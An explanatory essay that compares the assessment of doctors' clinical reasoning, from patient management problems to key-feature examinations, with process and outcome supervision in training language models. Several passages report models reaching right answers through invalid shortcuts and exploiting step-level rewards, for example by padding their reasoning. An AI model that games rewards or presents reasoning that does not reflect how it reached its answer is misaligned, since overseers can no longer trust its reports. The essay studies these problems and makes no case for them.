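# Assessing clinicians' reasoning, and what it teaches about process-level supervision of AI

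## Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

Clinical reasoning is how a doctor gets from a patient's history, examination and test results to a diagnosis and a plan. Medical educators have tried for about sixty years to score that reasoning separately from the diagnosis. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, faced the same measurement problem when they began to reward a model for the steps it writes before its answer as well as for the answer.

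Suppose a 60-year-old woman becomes breathless ten days after a knee replacement and feels a sharp pain whenever she breathes in. Two trainees examine her and both diagnose pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the arteries of the lung), which a scan confirms. One trainee reasoned from the recent operation, a swollen calf, a low oxygen level and a chest X-ray that showed no pneumonia. The other had seen a clot in a breathless patient the week before and has suspected one in every breathless patient since. An examiner who sees only the diagnoses has to give both trainees full marks, even though the second is more likely to misdiagnose a breathless patient who has heart failure.

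A language model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained a model on its own solutions to grade-school math problems, keeping those that reached the right number regardless of the working. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out 6 masks a day, wrote that there are "2 days in a day", doubled the 6 and gave the correct answer, 12. Human raters found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of this model's solutions with correct answers, compared with 11.4% for a model trained to imitate full worked solutions, although the two models got almost the same share of final answers wrong (23.5% and 22.3%).

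Medical models show the pattern more strongly. In *CARE*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to read a small model's reasoning on 500 medical exam questions it had answered correctly. The model had been trained with rewards for final answers. By majority vote, the experts judged 45% of the rationales to be shortcuts, meaning that the stated reasoning was not enough to reach the answer. The researchers then added irrelevant symptoms and other noise to the questions, a test roughly like giving the second trainee another breathless patient. The model's accuracy fell by 15.3%, compared with 3.8% for a version whose training also required that the reasoning alone yield the answer. Final-answer training may have preserved the shortcuts more than it created them, since an automatic check for shortcuts already rejected 48.5% of correct responses at the start of the second version's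 training.

Stronger models have the problem too, at least in science and mathematics. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) audited frontier models on hard problems and found that 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from invalid shortcuts such as guessing. The true shares are probably higher, because their automatic judge detected only 61% of the shortcuts that human experts had confirmed. Final-answer training may be the cause, but this is still a conjecture.

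There is a simple reason to suspect it, which Zhou and colleagues spell out. A model that receives a question $x$ writes reasoning $r$ and then an answer $a$ with probability

$$\pi(r, a \mid x) = \pi(r \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, r).$$

Training on final answers gives a reward of 1 when $a$ is right, and the update raises both factors, so whatever reasoning preceded the right answer becomes more likely, sound or not. Over many questions, sound reasoning should still be rewarded more often, a hopeful view stated in the title of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). Its advantage shrinks as bad reasoning reaches the right answer by chance more often. A muddled derivation seldom produces the right integer, but a blind guess among four options is right one time in four. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical model whose reinforcement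 learning used only multiple-choice questions, and acknowledges that this made the model prone to reaching right answers through flawed reasoning.

### Outcome supervision and process supervision

*Outcome supervision* means training or grading by the final answer alone. *Process supervision* means training or grading by the quality of the intermediate steps. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the trade-off between them. An outcome reward is reliable when the answer checker is trustworthy, but it is a single number for the whole response and doesn't show which step helped. Step rewards give feedback throughout the response, but they usually come from a learned model, which can be biased.

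That learned model is a *process reward model*, which scores each step of another model's reasoning. Developers can use the scores as a training signal or to choose among answers. Given the question and the first $t$ steps, the model estimates the probability $p_t$ that step $t$ is correct. To compare whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores into one number. A common choice is the product $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T$, the estimated probability that every step is right. Five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77. If one of the five drops to 0.2, the product falls to 0.16, so a single bad step can give an otherwise sound solution a low score.

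Uesato and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of process and outcome supervision on a language task. Human annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model-written solutions. Six months later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI on a far larger scale and with harder, competition-style mathematics. People labelled about 800,000 steps, from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, as positive, negative or neutral. The process reward model trained on those labels then picked one solution per problem from a large pool, and its picks were correct for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics examination questions, its picks were correct 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a simple majority vote. Lightman and colleagues wrote that it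 was unknown whether the advantage would hold outside mathematics.

Step-level rewards have since spread, but they have not become the dominant method. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, found them in use from coding to robotics, but rated them as needing more resources and being easier to game than outcome rewards. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys work up to July 2026 and describes a field that relies increasingly on sparse outcome rewards and treats step scores as proxies until they are calibrated. The literature review in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) reports that purpose-built process reward models do worse than general language models prompted to judge the steps when the problems differ in kind from those the reward models were trained on.

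### Why medicine is harder than mathematics

Mathematics suits step-by-step grading because a valid derivation cannot end in a wrong answer. Lightman and colleagues used this to choose which solutions to send to their labellers. They favoured convincing solutions with wrong final answers, since each had to contain at least one bad step that the reward model had missed.

In diagnosis, good reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Suppose nine in ten sore throats of a certain kind are viral. A doctor who calls the tenth one viral has reasoned well but is wrong, and an assessor who looks for the bad step will either find none or invent one. Uesato and colleagues had their annotators mark a step as a major mistake if the solver would need to undo it to reach the correct solution. Under that rule, a doctor would be marked down for every sensible step towards diagnosing the common disease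 in a patient who has the rare one.

When language models answer medical questions, the quality of their reasoning doesn't always match the correctness of their answers. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* includes one case of flawed reasoning with a correct answer and another of partly correct reasoning with a wrong one. In a physician's review reported in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, a model followed a sound diagnostic path in a case of flushing caused by the drug niacin but then chose the wrong treatment. These are single cases, so they don't show how often such mismatches occur, but they are consistent with Uesato and colleagues' expectation that process and outcome would track each other more closely in mathematics than elsewhere.

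The evidence in a clinical case is also incomplete at the start, unlike in a mathematics problem, and part of the skill is deciding what to gather. *TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated consultations in which the model has to ask questions and order tests before it can see the findings, typically over 20 to 30 decisions. The trained model named the right disease in 37.1% of cases. The figure fell to 32.5% when the model was also required to have obtained at least half of the supporting test evidence, so roughly one correct diagnosis in eight rested on less than half of that evidence. Someone grading the reasoning has to decide whether such a diagnosis was efficient or careless, and the answer may differ from case to case.

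Graders can also disagree about whether reasoning is correct. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, two clinicians independently graded 40 explanations that GPT-4o had written for electrocardiogram images. They differed on five, even though they had only three grades to choose from (correct, partially correct, completely incorrect). Raters of mathematical steps disagree as well. The 19.8% error figure for the answer-trained model of Uesato and colleagues becomes 7.9% if both raters must see an error and 31.7% if one is enough. Two people can usually settle a dispute over a line of algebra by working it through, but clinicians who disagree about whether a finding justified a test may have no such procedure, and their time costs more. Zhou and colleagues say medical reasoning differs from mathematics and programming in lacking cheap, reliable checkers.

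### What makes a score trustworthy

In educational testing, *reliability* is how far a score would repeat with other cases, other raters or another occasion, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two electrocardiogram readers illustrate reliability across raters. They agreed on 35 of 40 explanations, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. For another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, they agreed on a larger share of explanations, 34 of 37, but kappa was lower, at about 0.67. Neither kappa measures whether the models would earn the same grades on a different set of tracings.

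*Validity* is how far evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a score. A score on a multiple-choice exam may be good evidence that a trainee knows the causes of breathlessness but poor evidence that the trainee can work up a breathless patient.

*Response process* is how a test-taker, or the expert who sets the answer key, chooses an answer. If candidates thinking aloud during an examination reveal that they pick the longest option, their scores do not measure what the examiners supposed, even if the scores are repeatable. Uesato and colleagues warned that a language model's written reasoning need not represent the computation that produced its answer, even though it looks like a think-aloud record.

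*Incremental validity* is how much a score improves prediction beyond a score that is easier to obtain. If adding marks for reasoning to marks for the diagnosis doesn't better predict a trainee's later performance, the examiners have wasted the time they spent reading the reasoning.

The early mathematics results show how easily a step score can fail on this last count. Uesato and colleagues used a reward model to choose among answers from a model trained on worked solutions. When the reward model was trained only on final answers, 4.4% of the correct answers contained a wrong step. Training it on human step labels lowered that to 3.5%, a difference far smaller than the disagreement between raters. The reward model trained on final answers had apparently learned to recognise good steps without step labels, since its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer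 labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that this might be peculiar to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers. Lightman and colleagues, with many more labels and harder problems, found a clear gain from step labels and attributed the difference between the two results to scale.

Many testing specialists now work from the account of validity that the American psychologist Samuel Messick gave in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He argued that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score and the actions they take on it, not to the test itself. A score fit for one use may therefore be unfit for another, and each new use needs its own evidence. For example, Lightman and colleagues held the model that wrote the solutions fixed and used the step scores only to choose among finished solutions. Their result supports that use. Using the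 scores as a reward in training is a different use, because the model then changes in response to the score, and in later experiments models have exploited it.

What counts as a grading error also depends on what the grade is for. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) argues that in AI training, rewarding a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a mistake only if the designer meant the reward to reflect valid reasoning. Ren and colleagues describe a model that had to find six consecutive primes from their 32-digit product. It estimated their size from the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until a set matched. This would satisfy someone who only wanted the primes, but it gives almost no evidence of skill in number theory, which the problem was meant to test.

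Messick named two ways for a score to go wrong. It can leave out part of the ability in question, as a diagnosis-only mark leaves out the work-up. It can also reflect something irrelevant, such as a clue in the format that lets people answer well without using the ability. Such irrelevant influences make gaming possible, which means raising a score without improving the ability it is meant to measure (in AI training this is usually called reward hacking). Rewarding reasoning steps can create more opportunities for gaming, for instance if a trainee or a model scores higher simply by writing more steps. Anyone who proposes to score reasoning, in a medical school or an AI laboratory, therefore needs to ask whether the score measures reasoning that the answer does not already reveal, and whether a trainee or a model can raise it without reasoning any better.

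## Patient management problems: credit for every step

In the 1960s, medical educators in the United States began to test clinical reasoning with written simulations called patient management problems. A booklet described a patient, and the candidate chose from a long list of history questions, physical examinations, tests and treatments. Each option carried positive or negative marks, and the candidate's score was the sum of the marks for the chosen options. This was a form of process supervision, because candidates earned most of their marks for the steps leading to the diagnosis.

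Vu (1979), in *Medical problem-solving assessment*, describes the version used by the US National Board of Medical Examiners. Candidates read about a patient, chose what to do, and removed ink from a block in the answer booklet to reveal the result of each choice, such as a laboratory value. They used that result to make their next decision. They could not withdraw a choice, because the examiners could see every block they had uncovered. The score was the number of indicated steps chosen plus the number of wrong ones avoided.

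McGuire and Babbott at the University of Illinois developed a freer version. They gave candidates less information at the start and let the case branch according to their choices, so that several routes could end well. They also split the result into five scores: efficiency, proficiency, errors of omission, errors of commission and an overall index.

### The search for a general skill

The examiners hoped to measure a problem-solving ability that a doctor would bring to any patient. If such an ability existed, a few long cases would be enough, because a candidate who worked up chest pain well would also work up a headache well. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* (Servant-Miklos, 2018) traces the idea to the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who began in the 1950s to model people as general problem-solvers whose skill did not depend on what they knew about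 the problem.

A reliability coefficient from a single patient problem can only reflect how consistently a candidate chose within that problem, where one choice often leads to the next. It can't show whether the candidate would do as well with another patient. McGuire and Babbott's early coefficients of 0.75 to 0.85 came from tests made of a single long problem, so they supported the use of a few long cases less than they seemed to.

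In the early 1970s, two research groups set out to observe the general skill directly: Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka at Michigan State University, and Barrows, Neufeld and Norman at McMaster University in Canada. Both groups watched experienced doctors and students examine actors who played patients. The Michigan State participants thought aloud as they worked, while those at McMaster watched a videotape of the consultation afterwards and recalled what they had been thinking.

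Norman (2005) recounts in *Research in clinical reasoning* that both groups saw clinicians form several possible diagnoses within minutes of meeting the patient, then gather information to confirm or exclude them. Students did this too. Experts produced better hypotheses than novices, but not more of them or sooner. The accuracy of those early hypotheses strongly predicted whether the final diagnosis was right.

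The McMaster group checked whether ordinary doctors worked this way. For *The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice* (1982), Barrows, Norman and colleagues picked 18 family physicians and 19 general internists at random and studied 62 of their consultations with simulated patients. The doctors formed several hypotheses early and chose their questions to decide between them, rather than gathering a complete set of facts through routine inquiry before considering the diagnosis.

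*Clinical problem-solving by medical students* (Neufeld, Norman and colleagues, 1981) is the study most damaging to the idea of a general skill. It compared students from three classes with a group of doctors, and followed 22 students with yearly observations from before their hospital placements until their first year after graduation. Diagnoses and treatment plans improved with training, but most measures of the reasoning process didn't change. The only process measure that rose with both training and the quality of the outcome was a score for the content of the student's hypotheses. An examiner would have learned almost nothing about a student's progress by counting hypotheses or timing the first one.

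Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues (1984), in *LCS*, pointed out that both projects had measured the form of diagnostic reasoning and largely neglected the medical knowledge in it, so these results don't show that experts and novices reason the same way. Where the two projects found differences, knowledge could explain them. The better doctors at Michigan State interpreted findings more accurately in light of the diseases they were considering, and the experienced doctors at McMaster considered different diseases. Feltovich and colleagues therefore chose heart cases whose early findings pointed strongly to the wrong disease and whose later findings contradicted it, so that only someone with precise knowledge of the first disease would know to drop it.

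Both groups also found that a doctor's success on one case was a poor predictor of success on the next. According to Norman, correlations between a doctor's scores on different problems were typically 0.1 to 0.3, so performance on one case accounted for between 1% and 9% of the variation between doctors on another. Elstein named this *content specificity*. It is a problem for the idea of a general skill, since the same doctor may look expert on one case and mediocre on the next. Elstein and colleagues acknowledged that their doctors may have been too alike, and the problems too few, for stable differences to appear, but far larger examinations later gave similar figures.

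Belief in a general problem-solving skill persisted despite the evidence against it. In 1985 McGuire, who had helped create the branching problems, wrote that professional evaluators "have been pursuing that chimera ever since", even though study after study had produced the same findings. By then McMaster had rebuilt its curriculum around problem-solving skills. Servant-Miklos reports that it abandoned that curriculum in 1993, after many of its students had failed the national medical examination. Elstein concluded in 2002 that problem-solving skill can be separated from medical knowledge in analysis but not in practice.

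### Thoroughness as a false sign of skill

Norman concludes that *thoroughness*, the amount of information a doctor gathers whether or not it bears on the decision, is a poor measure of expertise. This makes sense if good doctors let their hypotheses guide their questions. Kidney medicine may be an exception. Doctors in that field have to untangle many interacting laboratory values, and some studies found that experts remembered more of the numbers.

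Nendaz, Gut and colleagues (2006), in *Beyond Clinical Experience*, tested the point with six experienced internists, six trainee specialists and six senior students in Geneva. Each saw the same seven patients, played by actors. The internists collected 61 findings per case on average, against 77 for the trainees and 73 for the students, and took about 15 minutes, against 19 and 21. The internists made the right diagnosis in 81% of cases, against 45% and 36%. The difference in findings could be due to chance, but the difference in accuracy almost certainly isn't.

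The internists also collected more relevant findings, but this result is partly circular because Nendaz and colleagues scored a finding's relevance by the share of successful experts who had collected it, which favored the experts. A comparison that adjusted for experience is more informative. In it, people who considered the correct diagnosis within their first ten questions were far more likely to end with it. The estimate is very imprecise (odds ratio 24, confidence interval 2.7 to 222), but the direction is clear. Considering more hypotheses also helped slightly. The number of findings does not appear among the significant predictors.

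Examiners nevertheless find thoroughness hard to ignore. In *Observable phenomena that reveal medical students' clinical reasoning ability during expert assessment* (2017), experienced assessors watched students take histories and explained what they took as signs of reasoning. They thought less of students who gathered too little information for a proper list of possible diagnoses, and of students who took too long to reach an essential point. A human assessor can weigh these faults against each other case by case, but whoever wrote a patient management problem had to fix the balance in advance through the marks attached to each option.

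### What the option weights rewarded

The American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies specialists in the United States, published unusually full details of its scoring. *Reliability, validity and efficiency of multiple choice question and patient management problem* (Norcini, Swanson and colleagues, 1985) lists six categories of options, each with a typical weight. For each case, a committee put every option into one of these categories.

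Suppose a case concerns a man vomiting blood. It has four essential options, including an endoscopy to find the source of the bleeding, as well as eight useful options, ten neutral ones and five that are needless but harmless. A focused expert chooses the four essential options and one useful one. Another candidate ticks everything except the endoscopy.

| Category | Weight | Options in the invented case | Focused expert | Candidate who ticks nearly everything |
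|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicated and essential | +10 | 4 | 4 chosen: 40 | 3 chosen: 30 |
| Indicated but not essential | +5 | 8 | 1 chosen: 5 | 8 chosen: 40 |
| Neither indicated nor contraindicated | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 chosen: 0 |
| Not indicated but not harmful | −2 | 5 | 0 | 5 chosen: −10 |
| Not indicated, and expensive or somewhat dangerous | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not indicated and dangerous | −12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
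| **Total** | | **27** | **45** | **60** |

The second candidate scores 15 marks higher without finding out where the patient is bleeding. The board then rescaled the scores on each case to the same average and spread, but this would not change the order of the two candidates.

The weights also made guessing worthwhile. Suppose a candidate can't tell whether an option is useful (+5) or needless but harmless (−2), and puts the probability that it is useful at $p$. The expected gain from ticking it is

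$$5p - 2(1-p) = 7p - 2,$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above 2/7, or about 29%. A candidate who wanted marks should therefore tick any harmless-looking option with a three-in-ten chance of being useful. The heavier penalties did more to discourage guessing. If the alternative was an expensive or somewhat dangerous step (−6), ticking paid only when $p$ was above 55%. So a cautious candidate could raise the score by adding safe steps, much as a language model can collect step-by-step rewards by padding its reasoning.

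Vu reports a related complaint about the Illinois problems. Marshall (1977) noticed that candidates who confirmed the diagnosis with only the essential information scored the same as those who wandered through the case and collected a lot of data.

Doctors do seem to have done more on paper than with patients. Goran and colleagues (1973) compared how doctors and students handled urinary tract infection in a written problem and in practice. The participants were more thorough on paper, and those who did best on paper weren't consistently the best in practice. Vu advises caution about this study because the evidence about practice came from patients' charts, where doctors don't record everything they ask, and because the real patients weren't identical to the one on paper. Feightner and Norman (1976) avoided the difference between patients by presenting the same cases on paper and with actors.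 People's choices still differed between the two formats, from the history through to treatment.

The list of options may explain much of this, even without deliberate gaming. A doctor facing a patient has to think of a question before asking it, whereas a candidate with a booklet only has to recognise it. Testing specialists call this *cueing*. Vu cites evidence from the 1960s that cues raise scores, especially those of weaker students. When Martin (1975) gave physicians the same case in a format that made them write their own questions, they did worse on the history and physical examination than with the list. They did better on tests and treatment, but the uncued format also corrected their mistakes as they went, so it isn't clear what caused that improvement.

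### How much the problems added to multiple-choice questions

Defenders of patient management problems could accept these faults if the scores still measured something that cheaper tests missed, and for a long time they seemed to. Scores on the problems usually correlated with multiple-choice scores at between 0.2 and 0.5, which many researchers took to mean that the two tests measured different abilities. Helfer and Slater (1971) studied a related format, in which students worked through a case by choosing from 96 cards. Among 42 students, card scores correlated at 0.009 with a test of factual recall and at 0.60 with patient management problems. Helfer and Slater concluded that the cards measured the process of problem-solving and not recall.

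A low correlation can also mean that one of the tests is unreliable. Two scores that contain a lot of random error will agree poorly even if they measure the same ability. Statisticians estimate what the correlation would be without that error by dividing the observed correlation by a term that depends on the reliabilities of the two tests, $R_1$ and $R_2$:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_1 R_2}}.$$

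Suppose the true correlation is 0.92, the multiple-choice test has a reliability of 0.92, and the patient management test, with only one or two cases, has a reliability of 0.2. The observed correlation will be about 0.39, in the middle of the range that researchers had taken as evidence of a separate ability.

Norcini and colleagues had enough data to tell the two explanations apart. The board's certifying examination contained both formats, and 7,000 to 8,000 candidates sat it each year. The study included every first-time candidate whose training director had rated them on a nine-point scale. It also compared a "high" and a "low" group. The high group had graduated from North American medical schools, trained in one of 35 programmes that board members considered the best, and received superior ratings. The low group had graduated abroad, trained outside those programmes, and received ratings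 no better than satisfactory.

| | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated first-time candidates | 4,590 | 4,907 | 4,786 |
| Patient management problems | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Hours spent on them | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Reliability of the problems | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Reliability of the multiple-choice questions | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Correlation between the two, corrected | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
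| Problems' unique share of explained variance: directors' ratings | 3% | 9% | 13% |
| Problems' unique share of explained variance: high or low group | 1% | 7% | 8% |

With a long enough test, the evidence for a separate ability almost disappeared. The corrected correlations of 0.86 to 0.93 imply that, without random error, candidates who did well on one format would nearly always do well on the other.

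The last two rows of the table measure incremental validity. Norcini and colleagues used regression to estimate how well the two formats' scores together predicted each outcome, then divided the predictable part into what either format could supply and what only one could. Together, the formats explained 12% to 15% of the variation in directors' ratings. The problems' unique share was at most 13% of that explained variation, or less than 2% of the total. For membership of the high or low group, their unique share was at most about 4% of the total.

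The multiple-choice questions also made only a modest unique contribution, from 8% to 26% of the explained variance. In 1982 the two formats were about equal, and the problems were slightly better at predicting the directors' ratings. The results show that the problems mostly repeated, less reliably, what the multiple-choice questions had already measured, not that the problems were useless. The whole examination was no more reliable with the problems than without them, although they took up four and a half to six hours.

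### Why more cases beat more steps

The weak reliability of the problems follows from content specificity. If the average correlation between scores on two cases is $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test with $n$ cases:

$$R_n = \frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

With a correlation of $r = 0.2$, one case has a reliability of 0.2, four cases have 0.5, and eight have 0.67. Sixteen cases reach $3.2/4 = 0.8$, a common target for examinations that decide people's careers. At the board's pace of two and two-thirds problems an hour, sixteen cases take six hours. Reaching 0.8 would take 36 cases if the correlation were 0.1, and ten if it were 0.3.

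The board's reliabilities in the table imply average correlations between cases of about 0.14 to 0.18, which fit this range. The observational studies had found similar values with far fewer doctors, so their small samples can't have been the main reason for the low correlations.

Adding more cases improves reliability more than adding more steps to each case. Suppose that 20% of the variation in candidates' scores on one case reflects general competence, 60% reflects how well each candidate happens to know that kind of case, and 20% is noise from individual choices. With eight such cases, the reliability is 0.67. Doubling the number of steps in every case halves the noise from individual choices but doesn't reduce the case-specific part, so reliability rises only to 0.70. Doubling the number of cases reduces both, and reliability rises to 0.80. Even an unlimited number of steps in the original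 eight cases would give only 0.73.

Multiple-choice questions give more reliable scores for the same testing time because each one is close to being a new case. The board's average candidate answered about 30 ordinary multiple-choice questions in an hour. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the 1980 patient management problems would have needed about 27 hours to match the reliability that the multiple-choice questions reached in 7.4 hours.

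### The case for the format, and attempts to rescue it

The strongest attraction of the problems was their realism. Norcini and colleagues accept that working through one feels more like seeing a patient than answering a multiple-choice question does. There was also some evidence that scores rose with clinical experience. Vu describes a comparison by Schumacher, Burg and Taylor in which new doctors in their hospital year outscored third-year medical students on the National Board's problems. But a good test of knowledge might well have shown the same difference.

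Norcini and colleagues were also cautious about their own criteria. They didn't know how reliable the directors' ratings were and thought directors' standards might differ. The high and low groups differed in where people had studied as well as in performance. If both criteria mostly reflected knowledge, a real test of reasoning would look redundant even if it wasn't. Norcini and colleagues acknowledged that better measures of competence might give different results.

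This is a fair objection to the regression results, but it doesn't apply to the corrected correlations between the two formats, which don't depend on the ratings or the groups. By those correlations, multiple-choice scores leave between 14% and 26% of the stable differences in problem scores unexplained. Some of that remainder could reflect reasoning, but it could also reflect a habit of ticking many options.

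Another defence is that the board tested a poor version of the format. Its problems were linear and usually began by giving the candidate all the relevant history and examination findings, which left only tests and treatment to choose. Norcini and colleagues considered whether these were merely "glorified MCQs" and whether branching or uncued problems would measure more. They replied that such problems take longer, so an examination could include fewer of them, and content specificity would be an even bigger problem.

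Other researchers kept the problems but tried to fix the scoring. Donnelly (1976) proposed a simpler formula based on the relative value of good and bad choices, partly because the Illinois weights didn't distinguish a fatal mistake from one that caused only discomfort or expense. Marshall suggested a maximum mark for each section of a problem, so that extra steps would bring no extra credit. But this cap doesn't restore the importance of the essential steps. With a cap of 45 marks on the invented case, the candidate who forgot the endoscopy would get the same mark as the expert.

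*Strategies in comparison of methods for scoring patient management problems* (1988) reported the broadest test of rescoring, applying nine scoring systems to 16 problems from a certifying examination taken by 4,590 first-time candidates. The systems included counts of correct selections and of omissions, scores for data gathering alone or treatment alone, a pass or fail for each case, and a score derived from what experts had actually done. The nine sets of scores correlated highly with one another and with the multiple-choice scores. None added significantly to the multiple-choice scores' prediction of directors' ratings or group membership. So the weights can't have been the main problem, at least for this examination.

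A smaller study had more success by changing what candidates had to do. Cassidy, Maxim and Davis (1985), in *A Criterion-Referenced Approach to Measuring Medical Problem Solving*, gave 15 problems to 175 medical students and created a score that included an open-ended section where students listed the diagnoses they were considering. This score was better than the usual proficiency score at separating students who had mastered the material from those who hadn't. The result fits the McMaster finding that the content of a student's hypotheses was the one process measure that improved with training. But it is easier to improve on the proficiency score than to add information that multiple-choice questions don't already provide.

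No formula could settle which steps were right. In *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning*, van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2019) recall that experts who worked through the same problem took different routes and gave different credit to the same decisions. They explain that a clinical decision often has one or a few defensible answers, so examiners can write a key for it in advance. But clinicians can reach that decision by several good routes, and a fixed key will mark some of those routes down even if the test is well written. Examiners gradually replaced the long problems with short scenarios, and one examination in this format gives credit only for the critical decisions in each case.

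### From paper to computer

Another approach kept the long simulated case but moved it to a computer. The first computerised problems did little more than stop candidates from looking ahead or going back to add choices, which the paper versions couldn't fully prevent. According to Vu, Schumacher and colleagues found that this barely changed reliability or validity.

A more ambitious system grew out of a project at the University of Wisconsin, with support from the National Board and the American Board of Internal Medicine. Users were told to keep down risk to the patient, cost, length of hospital stay and delay before treatment, so doing more was no longer automatically better.

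By 1990 the National Board was running large trials of its own computer-based examination. *Scoring Computerized Patient Simulations* (Julian, 1990) explains that candidates saw no list of options, which removed the cueing. They typed in what they wanted to do, and the program matched their requests against 3,000 recognised actions. For each case, a committee wrote a key listing the actions it considered essential to take or to avoid. Candidates could earn partial credit for acting at the right time and in the right order, and could lose marks for requesting something risky that the case didn't call for.

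The trials also revealed mistakes in the keys. The National Board looked for scored actions with odd results, such as those for which strong candidates often failed to earn credit. One kind of key required candidates to request two actions in sequence, but the high scorers had requested both at once. The committee could then correct the key instead of penalising good candidates. It also reviewed actions that nobody had anticipated and considered adding them to the key, usually as risks to avoid. Written problems could not reveal such actions because candidates chose from fixed lists.

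Content specificity remained. Scores on the eight cases in the obstetrics and gynaecology trial correlated at 0.35 on average. That examination's reliability was 0.80, and the surgery examination's was 0.75. The correlations between cases are higher than those implied by the internal medicine problems, perhaps because each trial stayed within one specialty. Even so, examiners would have learned little about a student from a single case.

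Some current simulations still reward thoroughness. *Comparison of Physician Assistant and Medical Students' Clinical Reasoning Processes* (2025) used eCREST, an online tool in which students question and examine a virtual patient. For one of the cases, a panel of general practitioners judged 20 of the 32 available questions essential. The data-gathering score was the percentage of those 20 that a student asked, so a student who asked all 32 would get 100%.

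*Using Virtual Patients to Explore the Clinical Reasoning Skills of Medical Students* (2021) used the same tool but added a second score, the share of a student's questions and examinations that were relevant. If only the 20 essential questions counted as relevant, the student who asked all 32 would score 62.5% for relevance, while one who asked only ten essential questions would score 100% for relevance but 50% for completeness. To rank these two students, an examiner still has to decide how many needless questions are as bad as one omission. The board's committee made this choice when it set a missed essential step at 10 marks and a harmless extra one at 2.

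## Key-feature examinations: credit only for the critical decisions

Candidates could earn most of their marks on a patient management problem from steps that made little difference to the patient, and rescoring the problems hadn't helped much. In the 1980s Georges Bordage and Gordon Page argued that resolving any case depends on a few critical decisions or actions, which they called its *key features*, and suggested that examiners ask only about these. Testing key features is still a form of process supervision, but it covers only a few chosen steps.

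The Medical Council of Canada, which runs the country's qualifying examination for new doctors, replaced patient management problems with this format in 1992. Its *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* (2012) give the example of a patient with knee pain. The key feature may be to consider septic arthritis, an infection inside the joint, because new doctors are likely to miss it. A candidate gets the mark for listing septic arthritis and nothing for other diagnoses, even sensible ones.

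The council's definition also includes steps that candidates often get wrong or that doctors find difficult in practice. A step that everyone gets right may be vital to the patient, but it doesn't help examiners separate strong candidates from weak ones.

Asking less about each case leaves time for more cases. According to the guidelines, a half-day examination fits 10 to 12 patient management problems or 30 to 40 key-feature cases. Content specificity makes this a large advantage. The Canadian examination had 36 cases in 2012, enough for a reliability of 0.80 even if scores on different cases correlated at only 0.1, whereas 11 cases would give 0.55.

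### Building a problem

*A practical guide to assessing clinical decision-making skills using the key features* (Farmer and Page, 2005) explains how to write a key-feature problem. A small group of practising doctors takes a complaint from the examination's blueprint, such as diarrhoea, recalls several real patients who had it, and asks which steps were essential to resolving the complaint. New writers find it hardest to separate the critical steps from those that are merely appropriate, and the group has to discuss each step until it agrees.

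The group picks one patient and writes a scenario. If the key features concern diagnosis, the scenario gives only the complaint and a little background, while scenarios about treatment are longer and include test results. Two or three questions follow, each testing one or more key features. Writers can reveal new information between questions, so the case can develop as it would in practice.

Under the council's guidelines, a question is poor if a candidate could answer it without reading the case. Asking for the complications of type 1 diabetes in pregnancy fails this check, even if the question follows a description of a pregnant woman with diabetes. Describing a woman whose diabetes is poorly controlled and asking which tests to order now would pass.

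Candidates either write a few words or choose from a menu of up to 25 options. The writers prepare a key that lists the right answers, acceptable synonyms and the marks for each. More important answers can carry two or three marks, but Farmer and Page advise keeping the weights simple because elaborate ones don't improve reliability. They also reject negative marks because these can separate candidates by their willingness to take risks. Instead, a candidate can lose all the marks for a question by leaving out an indispensable answer or choosing a dangerous one. Finally, colleagues who haven't seen the problem try it, and the writers check the answers against the medical literature.

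### The diarrhoea problem

Farmer and Page reproduce a problem written for the Canadian examination. A 35-year-old woman has had 15 watery bowel movements in 24 hours. Her mouth is dry, her pulse is fast, and her blood pressure falls from 105/50 lying down to 90/40 standing. She works as a cook in a long-term care home and has come straight from her shift. The key features are recognising that she is dehydrated, treating the dehydration, and considering whether she could infect other people.

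The first question asks candidates to list up to three clinical problems to focus on immediately. Only dehydration, or a synonym such as fluid loss, earns the one mark, and a candidate who lists more than three problems gets zero. In the second question, candidates choose up to three of 16 treatments.

In the third question, candidates decide what else to do once the woman's acute condition is under control. They may choose up to four of ten measures, or "none". They earn one mark each for precautions against spreading the infection through stool, notifying the public health authority, stool cultures, and time off work. They get no marks for the question if they choose either to give immune globulin (an injection of antibodies) to patients at the care home or to isolate the woman strictly. The remaining four measures, such as a colonoscopy, do not affect the score.

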